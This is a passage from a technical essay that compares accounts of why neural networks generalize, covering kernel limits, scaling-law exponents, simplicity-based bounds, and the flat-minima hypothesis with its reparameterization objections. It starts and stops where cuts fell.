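This inference is strong only if the effect has the same cause in both kinds of model. Birds and balloons both stay in the air, but wings still explain how birds do it. Belkin and colleagues themselves mention the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new example the label of the most similar training example. It fits the training data exactly, and with unlimited data its error is at most twice the lowest possible. Chatterjee and Zielinski add that decision trees can also memorise random labels and generalise from real ones. Neither method uses a kernel or gradient descent, so if a shared effect always ruled out explanations specific to one method, these cases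 would also rule out explanations based on the properties of kernels.

The evidence of a common cause is better for kernel machines and neural networks. A kernel machine is equivalent to a two-layer network with a frozen first layer, and in the kernel limit gradient descent takes a very wide network to the same smallest-norm exact fit as the corresponding kernel machine. It is therefore reasonable to infer that fitting noise does so little harm in both for the same reason.

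It does not explain how accurate a network is. The convolutional network that averages over image positions was more accurate on CIFAR-10 than its own kernel, so something the kernel lacks must account for the difference. Belkin and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they conjecture that fully connected networks have biases similar to those of kernel methods, while convolutional networks seem to have strong biases suited to images.

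### Explanations of scaling-law exponents

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power law in the amount of training data, toward a floor that more data can't lower. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes 8 times the data if the exponent is 1/3, and about 136 times if it is 0.141.

In kernel regression the exponent depends on the eigenvalues and the target. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as a power law and the target's squared component along the i-th pattern falls as i^(−1.3). With n examples the kernel learns roughly the first n patterns, so the sum of the remaining squared components falls as n^(−0.3). A theorist can make this calculation in advance for a given kernel and labelled dataset. Vyas and colleagues measured higher exponents for trained networks than for the kernels. In a solvable model by Blake Bordelon, Alexander Atanasov and Cengiz Pehlevan, feature learning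 nearly doubles the exponent for training time on tasks that are hard for the initial kernel and leaves it unchanged on easier ones.

Another explanation uses the dimension of the data. If the data lie near a surface of dimension d, then n examples leave gaps of about n^(−1/d) between them, and the error falls as a power of the gap size. In ten dimensions, halving the gaps takes about 1,000 times as many examples. Predicting the exponent requires measuring the dimension and knowing how smoothly the target varies.

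Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from text itself. They measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The correlation between two tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, chance fluctuations have a size of about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its floor as n^(−γ). If the model quickly learns everything within reach, its loss approaches the floor as

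P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia text, the exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on each collection, and the measured curves were consistent with these exponents. The two statistics also predict how the loss at one context length relates to the loss at another. After rescaling, the curves for different context lengths nearly coincided, so the theory unifies them in Myrvold's sense.

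This derivation comes closest to predicting an exponent in advance, although Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from the losses of trained language models. The estimates agreed across several architectures, which supports treating γ as a property of the text. Their tests cover dependencies over a few tokens to a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models use contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. They also expect the derivation to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, which can't learn quickly enough within the reachable distance.

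In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Debowski (2025) attempts a longer derivation, from the power law in word frequencies, through the growth of vocabulary and entropy with text length, to the scaling laws. If every step holds, word counts give information about loss curves. Cagnetta and colleagues call the construction highly stylized and say it is unclear how well it captures long-range dependencies.

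In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue instead that the exponent for time and data is about 1/3 whatever the details of the data. They attribute it to the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. If the model already ranks the correct answer first almost everywhere, it can reduce its loss mainly by increasing the overall size b of its scores. Only inputs near a boundary between two answers, a fraction of about 1/b, still contribute much, so the loss is about 1/b and its gradient is about 1/b². Under gradient descent, b grows at that rate, so b³ is proportional to time t and the loss is proportional to t^(−1/3). When every step uses fresh data, the same exponent applies to the amount of data.

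For the Chinchilla language models, Liu and Gore cite exponents of 0.28 from the original paper and 0.37 from a replication, and call both close to 1/3. But the agreement is loose, because halving the reducible loss takes about 12 times the data at 0.28 and 6.5 times at 0.37. They suggest that data-dependent exponents describe early training, when the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that 1/3 describes later training. They leave open what conditions separate the two regimes. Until someone can identify the regime without relying on the exponent, supporters of either explanation can attribute an exponent that doesn't fit theirs to the other regime.

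Different optimizers can share an exponent for how loss falls with the amount of data even when they don't share one for how it falls over time. In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) trained a single softmax layer with seven optimizers. With stochastic gradient descent, the loss fell over time with an exponent of about 0.34. With Adam, which rescales the update of each parameter, no single exponent fitted the curve. But when they chose the best learning rate and batch size for each amount of data, the lowest loss fell as the amount of data grew, with an exponent of 0.341 for both optimizers.

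In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) found a different result for regression on fixed random features, where optimizers that rescale the gradient gave steeper power laws. The experiments used different models, so they do not contradict each other, but together they are evidence against a single exponent for every kind of model.

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) provide evidence against both camps. They trained language-model architectures to predict random walks on graphs and found scaling laws even though the data correlations followed no power law, so scaling laws do not require power laws in the data. But when they trained on text generated by progressively simpler language models, the exponents changed steadily, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the exponent does not depend on the data.

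### The claim that networks prefer simple solutions

A common explanation of generalization is that networks prefer simple solutions. This explanation seems to cover the smallest exact fit, the sparse fit of the diagonal network, the early learning of patterns with large eigenvalues, and short descriptions. It is a poor pattern of argument on Kitcher's criterion, because almost any solution is simple in some sense. For example, the diagonal network ends near the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares when its initial weights are large, and near a sparse fit when they are small. Both outcomes are consistent with a preference for simplicity, so that preference would not have predicted either one.

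The claim that networks prefer simple solutions can unify phenomena once somebody fixes a measure of simplicity. Deep linear networks, which Simon and colleagues use as an example, learn input-output patterns one at a time, strongest first. A pattern's strength therefore determines when the network learns it and whether the network will have learned it if training stops early. Smaller initial weights and greater depth strengthen this bias. Measuring the order of learning then gives information about the solution that the claim alone does not.

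The table compares the five accounts on this basis. "Derived" means the phenomenon follows mathematically in at least one model, "compatible" means the account needs an extra assumption to explain it, and "silent" means the account gives no result in the regime where the phenomenon occurs. Singular learning theory is rated "silent" on scaling exponents because its formula for excess error, λ/n, gives an exponent of 1 and applies only when data are plentiful for a network of fixed size.

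| Account | Generalizing from real labels, memorising random ones | Double descent | Order of learning | Learned features | Scaling-law exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel limit | Derived | Derived | Derived | Silent | Derived, for kernels |
| Mean-field limit | Silent | Silent | Compatible | Derived | Compatible |
| Implicit bias | Derived, for linear models | Derived, for linear models | Derived, for deep linear networks | Derived, for diagonal networks | Silent |
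| Singular learning theory | Compatible | Silent | Compatible | Silent | Silent |
| Compression account | Compatible | Compatible | Silent | Silent | Compatible |

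## Simplicity of theories and simplicity of networks

The word "simplicity" has two meanings in debates about neural networks. Kuhn's criterion applies to theories, and one way to measure a theory's simplicity is to count the constants a researcher must fit before it yields a prediction. The other meaning applies to the function a trained network computes, which is said to be a simple one among all those that fit the data. Neither kind of simplicity implies the other. The kernel limit has no constants to fit, but it allows a network to learn a very complicated function if the kernel's large eigenvalues belong to complicated patterns. Conversely, a theory with dozens of adjustable constants could imply that networks learn only straight lines.

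### Adjustable parts in a theory

In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994), the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued that simplicity matters because adjustable parameters harm prediction. When a scientist fits a curve to noisy data, each adjustable parameter partly fits the noise, which improves the fit to those data but worsens the fit to new data from the same source.

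Forster and Sober relied on a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. It uses the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a curve gives to the data. On average, adjusting one constant raises the log-likelihood of the old data by ½ above the level that the constant's best value would reach, and lowers that of an equal amount of new data by ½ below it. To estimate how well a family of curves will predict, one therefore subtracts 1 for each of its k adjustable constants:

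estimated log-likelihood of new data = log-likelihood of old data − k

Suppose that a straight line, with two constants, reaches a log-likelihood of −24, and a cubic curve, with four, reaches −23. The cubic fits better, but subtracting one for each constant gives estimates of −26 for the line and −27 for the cubic, so the line should predict better. The same reasoning favours a theory that explains two phenomena with one constant over a pair of theories that need one each. It also counts against ad hoc repairs, which usually add adjustable constants.

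The argument assumes that the data pin down each constant, but not that nature is simple. It also implies that simplicity matters less as data accumulate, because the penalty stays the same while the difference in fit grows. If a theory's log-likelihood is worse by 0.01 per observation, having five fewer constants compensates for this only up to 500 observations. Researchers can train thousands of networks, so a simple theory of deep learning with a systematic error soon loses its advantage.

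A network's weights are not adjustable parts of a theory about the network, because the theory has to predict them or do without them. The relevant freedom is what a researcher can still choose once the network, the data and the training procedure are given:

| Account | What a researcher can still choose |
|---|---|
| Kernel limit | Whether the network counts as lazy |
| Mean-field limit | Whether the network counts as wide enough |
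| Implicit bias | The quantity that training keeps small, except in models where someone has derived it |
| Singular learning theory | The prior, the settings of the method that estimates λ, and whether training ends up where the posterior puts its weight |
| Compression account | The code and the method of compressing the network |

The two infinite-width limits leave researchers the least freedom. If the kernel limit gives the wrong exponent for a learning curve, tuning a constant cannot hide the error. The freedom to choose settings when estimating λ does no harm if the researcher fixes them before comparing the estimates with test error, but not if she tries several and keeps the one that agrees.

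Choosing the best option from a list adds little risk of overfitting if the list was written beforehand. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, considered a practitioner who picks the best of 100 million models by their accuracy on 20,000 held-out examples. They calculated that, with 99% probability, the chosen model's error on new data is less than 3.4 percentage points above its held-out error. Their formula as printed gives a smaller margin, 2.4 points. The margin depends on the number of options only through its logarithm. Implicit-bias theorists could therefore pick one measure of simplicity from a list of a hundred with very little added risk of overfitting, but nobody has written such a list for practical networks.

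### The argument against the new Occam's razor

For the second meaning of simplicity, the sharpest criticism comes from Sterkenburg and colleagues. Their argument has five premises:

1. Statistical learning theory links the simplicity of a model class to generalization by a theorem.
2. Networks that fit their training data exactly do not meet the theorem's conditions.
3. Newer accounts appeal instead to the simplicity of the single function that training selects.
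4. Whether a single function counts as simple depends on the language that describes it.
5. No known theorem links the simplicity of single functions to generalization.

They conclude that the step from "simple" to "generalizes well" is an assumption about the data. The word "simplicity" makes this easy to miss, because the assumption then looks like Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

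The theorem in the first premise measures the richness of a class by its VC dimension. For functions that answer yes or no, this is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If it is finite, training error is a reliable guide to true risk once there are enough examples, and a smaller value means fewer examples are needed. The complexity of the individual functions doesn't matter, so a class of two functions, each a random table of a million answers, has as good a guarantee as a class of two straight lines. A learner can also use a very rich class and still have a guarantee if it accepts some training error to stay in a simpler subclass, and neither guarantee assumes that the world is simple.

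Both sides of the debate accept that interpolating networks fall outside these conditions. The random-label experiment showed that the class is too rich, and label noise makes the problem worse. If 10% of all labels are wrong at random, a network that fits its training labels exactly has zero training error but a true risk of at least 10%. Any valid bound on the gap between the two must then be at least 10%, however many examples there are.

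The third premise describes the literature fairly. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the same three steps in work on small norms, smooth functions and short descriptions. In each case, researchers argue that training favors some exact fits over others, that the favored fits are simple, and that simple fits generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues object only that the last step lacks support.

### One constant, infinite capacity

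Counting adjustable constants is not a reliable way to measure simplicity, as the family of functions sin(αx) shows. Its only adjustable constant is α. Suppose that a function in this family answers "yes" when sin(αx) is positive, and that the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 have the labels yes, no and yes. Setting α to 101π makes αx equal to 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive, as required.

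The method extends to any number of inputs of the form 10⁻ⁱ. The number α/π is 1 plus the sum of 10ⁱ over all inputs that should get a "no", so its digits store the labels. Because this works for every list of labels, the family has infinite VC dimension, although, like the straight lines y = ax, it has only one constant.

Akaike's penalty would count only one constant for this family, but his calculation does not apply because the fit varies erratically with α. Networks in which many parameter settings give the same function violate his conditions in a different way. The number of adjustable parts is therefore only a rough guide for theories, as it is for networks.

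Description length does reflect the family's flexibility, since reproducing the labels of n inputs takes an α with about n digits. But description length depends on the language. In a language with a one-word name for a particular random table of 50,000 labels, that table is simpler than the rule that cats have pointed ears. The structure of a learning problem doesn't rule out such a language. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that choosing a language is part of the assumption that simple functions are better.

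### Bounds that weight functions by description length

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) defends the opposite view, arguing that a good learner combines a very flexible class of functions with a soft preference for simple ones. To illustrate this, Wilson fitted a 15th-degree polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x, so that the polynomial uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. On three regression problems and at every sample size, it did at least as well as a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial. A 150th-degree polynomial penalised in this way can fit pure noise exactly and still describe structured data reasonably well.

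Wilson's main evidence is a theorem about countable collections of functions, which seems to contradict the premise that no such theorem exists. Before seeing the data, give every function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the collection satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which for one function h chosen in advance limits the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by t or more to e^(−2nt²). Each function gets its own margin t, chosen to make this limit equal to P(h)δ. The weights P(h) add up to at most 1, so the limits add up to at most δ. All the margins therefore hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever function training selects.

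Wilson sets the weight of a function to 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute K in general, but the size of the stored network file, plus a small correction, gives an upper limit on it. For a network that fits 50,000 examples exactly and has a file of 10,000 bits, the theorem limits the error to 26% with 99% confidence. The counting argument behind the compression account gives 14% because it uses the perfect fit, but unlike the weighted theorem, it doesn't cover networks with training errors. Wilson cites a 16.6% limit, derived by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues in 2022, on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters. A network that fits random labels has no short file, which makes the limit useless, so the measure distinguishes the two runs of the random-label experiment.

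Simplicity does not appear in the theorem. A random table of labels and a straight line get the same guarantee if each has a weight of ½. The guarantee depends on choosing a few functions in advance, since only a few can have large weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as a version of the classical one. They add that the limit is tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions, which is an assumption about the learning problem.

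Their reply is correct, but the classical theory depends on the data in the same way. A small class guarantees a small gap whatever the data, but the true error is low only if some function in the class fits the data. A short file also guarantees a small gap whatever the data, and the error is low only if the network it describes fits. So the fifth premise is too strong for description length. Once someone has compressed a trained network under a code fixed in advance, a theorem connects the network's short description to its performance, but it does not explain why real labels allow such short descriptions.

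The premise stands for small norms and smoothness. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the available norm-based bounds use the norm to define a class and are typically uninformative for interpolating networks.

The weighted theorem also fails to explain exact fits to noisy labels. Suppose someone changes 10% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels at random. Any description that reproduces the altered list must record the changes, which takes about 39,000 bits on average even if the receiver already knows the true labels. The theorem's limit on the error then exceeds 50%, although a network that memorised the changes and was otherwise perfect would have an error of 10% on new examples with the same noise. Wilson shows that a related measure, the probability that a model assigns to its training labels before training, falls as more labels are altered. That measure changes in the right direction,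 but the theorem's limit is still far above the actual error.

### How much the language matters

Wilson answers the objection about languages with the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity. A program in any general-purpose programming language can be turned into a program in another by putting a translator in front of it, so the lengths of an object's shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most the length of the shortest translator. Wilson estimates this length at no more than a few kilobytes, which is negligible beside datasets of terabytes.

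However, the generalization theorem divides the description length by the number of examples, not by the size of the dataset in bytes. A one-kilobyte translator between description languages takes 8,000 bits. With the 50,000 training examples in CIFAR-10, those bits alone would put the bound on the error at about 24%. With a billion independent examples, they would put it at about 0.2%. Language-relativity is therefore a serious problem for bounds on CIFAR-10 and a minor one for very large datasets.

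This also assumes ordinary programming languages. If a language has a short name for one random table of labels, any translator from it to an ordinary language must contain the table. The fourth premise therefore still holds logically, but few people would choose such a language before seeing the labels, and choosing it afterwards would violate the theorem's conditions.

### Evidence that networks and data favour short descriptions

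Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data tend to have low complexity and that neural networks are biased towards low complexity too. They first proved that such a bias is necessary for learning. If the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier predicts them much better than guessing unless its description is nearly as long as the list of labels. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all learners do equally well on average over all possible labellings.

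They then used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and on most of them the compressed labels took far less space than a plain list. They also arranged tabular data, on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, as small images and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks generalized even though they are designed to detect local patterns and these images have none. Limits on their error based on description length came close to their test errors.

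Goldblum and colleagues tested language models on number sequences generated from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and this preference was stronger in larger versions. GPT-3 may have learned the preference from text in which simple sequences are common, so they also tested GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights. It produced repetitive sequences far more often than complex ones, so training cannot be the only source of the preference, although repetition is a narrow kind of simplicity.

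Such observations cannot show that a preference for simplicity causes good generalization. Mingard, Rees and colleagues came closer in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; published in 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*) by varying the strength of that preference. They used functions from seven yes/no inputs to one yes/no output. There are 128 combinations of inputs, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such functions. Networks learned the outputs for 64 combinations and were tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and one picked from these at random does no better on the test half, on average, than guessing.

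A function's complexity K was measured by how far its list of 128 outputs could be compressed. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, while the probability that a network with ordinary random weights computes a particular one of them falls roughly as 2^(−K). These effects cancel, so the function an untrained network computes is about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

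The result would be very different if the preference were slightly weaker and the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2). A function of complexity 20 would still be about a trillion times as probable as any single function of complexity 100. But there would be 2⁸⁰ times as many functions of complexity 100, so the network would be about a trillion times as likely to compute one of them as to compute one of complexity 20.

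Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions by starting from random weights eight times as large. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. After training, however, these networks made many more errors on simple targets than ordinary networks did. On complex targets, both kinds did poorly and the difference between them was smaller. Networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

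Larger initial weights also push a network towards lazy training, which offers a competing explanation. But in the small experiment, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions from the probabilities before training and the chance that a function fits the training examples. The predictions matched the networks well without taking feature learning into account, which favours the simplicity explanation, at least for that task. They claim only to explain why networks with surplus parameters generalize at all, and say that their methods are unlikely to explain what feature learning or careful tuning adds.

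### The fit between functions and data

The poor results on complex targets support Sterkenburg and colleagues' conclusion that a simplicity preference helps only if the data suit it. Wilson and Goldblum and colleagues agree that the data must be compressible, so the remaining dispute is whether they have given independent reasons to believe that the data are compressible. Much of their evidence comes from training networks to predict the labels, which shows that the labels are compressible, but they also use this compressibility to explain why the networks succeed. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to a similar inference, from the success of machine learning to a simple world, because they are looking for an explanation that runs in the opposite direction.

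Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, accept that stochastic gradient descent probably prefers functions with a small norm, but point out that this does not explain why such functions generalize. They attribute the generalization to the structure of photographs. Brightness usually changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge, and small-norm functions joined together approximate this pattern well. Few photographs are halfway between a cat and a dog, which also makes classification easier.

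Some of this structure can be measured without a neural network. In the 1990s, Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park and measured how much brightness varied at each spatial frequency k, with higher frequencies corresponding to finer detail. The variation fell as 1/k^(2−η), where η is a constant. This power law has no preferred scale, so enlarging part of a photograph leaves its statistics much the same. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks detect these regularities, including correlations among more than two pixels, and that they may fail on data without them.

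One of their referees objected that any feature of the data that helps learning is equivalent to a restriction on the functions a network can learn. The two may be mathematically equivalent, but they differ as explanations. A restriction to small-norm functions would not help if images were random pixels, so anyone who cites only the restriction still has to explain why it suits photographs.

Batterman and Woodward's account is much narrower than Wilson's. It is mainly about image classification, and the measurements do not yet give a numerical estimate of a network's test error. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard such local explanations as a retreat from a general principle of simplicity. They cite Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the preference built into ReLU networks is nearly optimal for images but poorly suited to other tasks, such as learning from tables. Goldblum and colleagues'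 convolutional networks did generalize on tables, so the two findings are compatible only if a preference can be good enough for a task without being the best.

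## The claim that flat minima generalize better

Besides small norms and short descriptions, researchers often point to the shape of the loss around the place where training stops. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the parameters move a little, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. The usual measures of sharpness come from the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, and its trace adds up the curvature in all directions.

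*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the flat-minima hypothesis as the claim that sharpness should correlate with the gap between training and validation accuracy. Many researchers also use the hypothesis as an explanation, claiming that networks generalize because training ends in flat minima. A correlation is not enough to support this explanation, since some other property could lower both sharpness and test error. Of the five accounts, the hypothesis takes its main argument from compression and its claim that training prefers flat minima from implicit bias.

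### Why flat minima might generalize

In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber called a minimum flat if it belongs to a large, unbroken region of weight settings that all give nearly the same error. They built an algorithm that searches for such regions. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) summarises their argument that a network in a flat region still works when its weights are imprecise, and so takes few bits to describe.

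Suppose the loss at a minimum has curvature h along one weight. An error of δ in that weight raises the loss by ½hδ², so if a rise of ε is acceptable, the weight can be off by up to √(2ε/h). Dividing the curvature by 100 makes the permitted error ten times as large, so describing the weight takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, fewer bits. Over a million such weights, that is 3.3 million fewer bits, and by the counting argument a shorter description gives a smaller upper bound on the test error.

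According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that a minimum should be both flat and equally flat for each parameter. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) says that they used the minimum description length principle less directly than its founders, who look for the shortest description of the data.

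Another argument assumes that the loss on new data is a slightly displaced copy of the training loss. If the minimum shifts by 0.1, the loss at the old minimum rises by 0.01 when the curvature is 2, but by 1 when the curvature is 200. PAC-Bayes bounds make a related idea rigorous by limiting the average error of a network with random noise added to its weights. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that the bound is tighter when more noise can be added without raising the loss. Both arguments assume that the distance between two parameter settings is meaningful.

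### The batch-size evidence

The hypothesis became popular through experiments on batch size, the number of examples that stochastic gradient descent uses to estimate each step. Practitioners typically use batches of 32 to 512, and larger ones often give worse test accuracy. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues presented numerical evidence in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) that large batches tend to lead to sharp minima and small batches to flat ones. They attributed the difference to the noise in small batches, which can push the weights out of a sharp basin. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) lists two further observations from the large-batch literature. The drop in accuracy seemed to remain even when researchers trained until the loss stopped improving, and small batches moved the weights farther from their starting point.

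Changing the batch size also changes the number of updates. With 50,000 images, a batch of 100 gives 500 updates per pass through the data, and a batch of 5,000 gives 10. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes later experiments showing that the loss of accuracy came from too few updates. When the learning rate was scaled in proportion to the batch size and raised gradually at the start of training, batches of up to 8,192 images did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet. Keskar and colleagues may still have been right that sharpness and test error rose together, but the batch size could have caused both.

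The claim that noise favours flat minima also has exceptions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) exactly solves a model whose minima vary widely in sharpness, with no upper limit. Stochastic gradient descent always reaches minima of the same sharpness, and label noise can determine that value. Training reduces gradient fluctuations in this model, which reduces sharpness only under special conditions.

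### Two minima that compute the same function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised the most important objection. It rests on reparameterization, a change of parameters that leaves the network's function unchanged. A network with two weights is enough to show the problem:

f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x)

Train it on the single example x = 1 with label 1, so that for positive w₁ the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 fits the example exactly. All these pairs compute the same function, which returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At each of them the Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, w₁² + w₂²:

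| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Sharpness | Largest rise in loss from a move of length 0.01 | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.0001 | ½ |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.005 | ½ |
| (0.01, 100) | about 10,000 | 0.5 | ½ |

Dinh and colleagues proved that this happens in ReLU networks generally. Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has a counterpart that computes the same function and is as sharp as one likes. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region doesn't solve the problem. In the example, that region is a strip along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and each doubling of w₁ adds the same area, so the total area is infinite. Every such minimum is therefore infinitely flat by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition.

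The learning coefficient avoids the problem because the strip's width shrinks like √ε at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) as the tolerance ε falls, even though the strip is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1). Estimates of the coefficient could still differ between the two points, since the sampler moves the weights in steps of a fixed size.

The description-length argument still holds in a changed form, in which each weight has its own precision. At weights (1, 1), each weight may be off by the same small amount t. At (10, 0.1), the first may be off by 10t and the second by only 0.1t, so the first needs 3.3 fewer bits, the second needs 3.3 more, and the total is the same. A code that rounds both weights to the same precision would need 6.6 more bits at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). Sharpness therefore reflects the choice of code as well as the complexity of the function.

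The objection refutes the idea that sharpness, as researchers usually measure it, causes poor generalization. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises the sharpness fifty-fold without changing any test result. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about norms. Doubling the weights of a linear classifier after training loosens any error bound based on their norm, but the classifier still gives every input the same label. In their view, the norm results from the interaction of the data and the training method, so it can be a useful sign of generalization without causing it.

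Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that the minima training actually reaches still tend to be flatter when they generalize well. Training is more likely to reach some equivalent settings than others. With a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), where the sharpness exceeds the stability threshold of 2/η, here 40. If two networks share a training recipe, their weights may have similar scales, and we may then learn something about their functions from raw sharpness. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* warns that the scales often differ when researchers compare optimizers.

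### Measures that ignore rescaling

Researchers have responded with measures of sharpness that are unaffected by rescaling. Adaptive sharpness measures how the loss changes when each weight is perturbed in proportion to its size. In the example, changing the weights by fractions u₁ and u₂ gives a loss of about ½(u₁ + u₂)² at every exact fit, so the adaptive sharpness is always 2. The Fisher–Rao norm multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Rescaling a weight by ten divides its gradient by ten, so the product stays the same.

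A sharpness measure can be invariant to rescaling and still change under other reparameterizations. For example, adding the same number to every score that enters a classifier's softmax leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the last layer has one input, fixed at 1, and two weights, 0.5 and −0.5, which are therefore the scores of two classes. Changing the weights to 10.5 and 9.5 adds 10 to both scores, so the probabilities stay the same. But adaptive sharpness, computed for these two weights, becomes 401 times as large because it depends on the sum of their squares.

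Relative flatness, which Henning Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines the products of the last layer's weights with the curvature of the loss. Despite its name, a larger value means a sharper minimum. In the two-class example, it depends only on the difference between the weights, so both pairs get the same value. Computing it takes a lot of computation, so researchers have used a simpler upper bound as a proxy. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) showed that shifting the scores can make this proxy arbitrarily large while the exact quantity stays fixed. For the two pairs of weights, the proxy again differs by a factor of 401. Even the common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the proxy on average. Opazo proposes subtracting the average of the class weights before computing the proxy.

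Exact relative flatness still depends on the network's confidence. If a two-class network gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, doubling its scores lowers the measure about 24-fold. The doubling can change test loss, but test error stays the same because every input keeps its predicted label.

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, aim for complete invariance. They define sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian and G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change of parameters alters the network's predictions. At a minimum of the loss, a smooth change of coordinates transforms G and H in the same way, so the trace stays the same.

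Their proof of invariance is sound if G has an inverse. In the two-weight network G has none, because moving along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 doesn't change the predictions. The redundancy behind Dinh and colleagues' objection therefore violates an assumption of the repair. The repair can also remove too much. With a squared loss, H equals G at any exact fit if both are computed on the training inputs. If G has an inverse, the measure then equals the number of parameters, whether the network has memorised the data or learned the rule.

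Ahmed and colleagues used the usual classification loss, for which the two matrices can differ. They report that their measure tracked generalization where the Hessian's trace did not, in a three-layer network on MNIST and a small image network on CIFAR-10. They note that they used only the diagonal of G, which is only approximately invariant.

### Correlations across thousands of networks

How informative a correlation is depends on the networks it was measured on. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. They varied batch size, dropout (switching off random neurons during training), learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer, and stopped every run at the same training loss. For each network they computed over 40 measures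 that might predict the generalization gap.

Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by Kendall's τ, which compares all pairs of networks. It is 1 if the network with the higher measure always has the larger generalization gap, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if the order is always reversed. A measure can score well for the wrong reason. One that captured only depth, and was random otherwise, would reach τ = 0.362 and order about 68% of the pairs correctly. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth measure scores 0.11 on this average.

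In Jiang and colleagues' controlled comparison, measures based on sharpness performed best overall, including PAC-Bayes quantities and the measure Keskar and colleagues used. Many measures based on norms correlated negatively with the generalization gap. The comparison is the best evidence that flatness correlates with better generalization, although it covers only one broad type of network and two sets of small images. Jiang and colleagues call it only a small step towards identifying causes.

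Dziugaite and colleagues objected that the averaging hides failures. A measure that is right in 95 settings and always wrong in five has an average error of only 5%. They varied width, depth, learning rate and training-set size on the same two datasets and tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. For each measure they recorded the worst error rate under any change of settings. By this worst-case standard, no measure did better than a coin flip, and every measure failed completely in at least one case.

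| Change between two networks | How well the measures predicted its effect on the gap |
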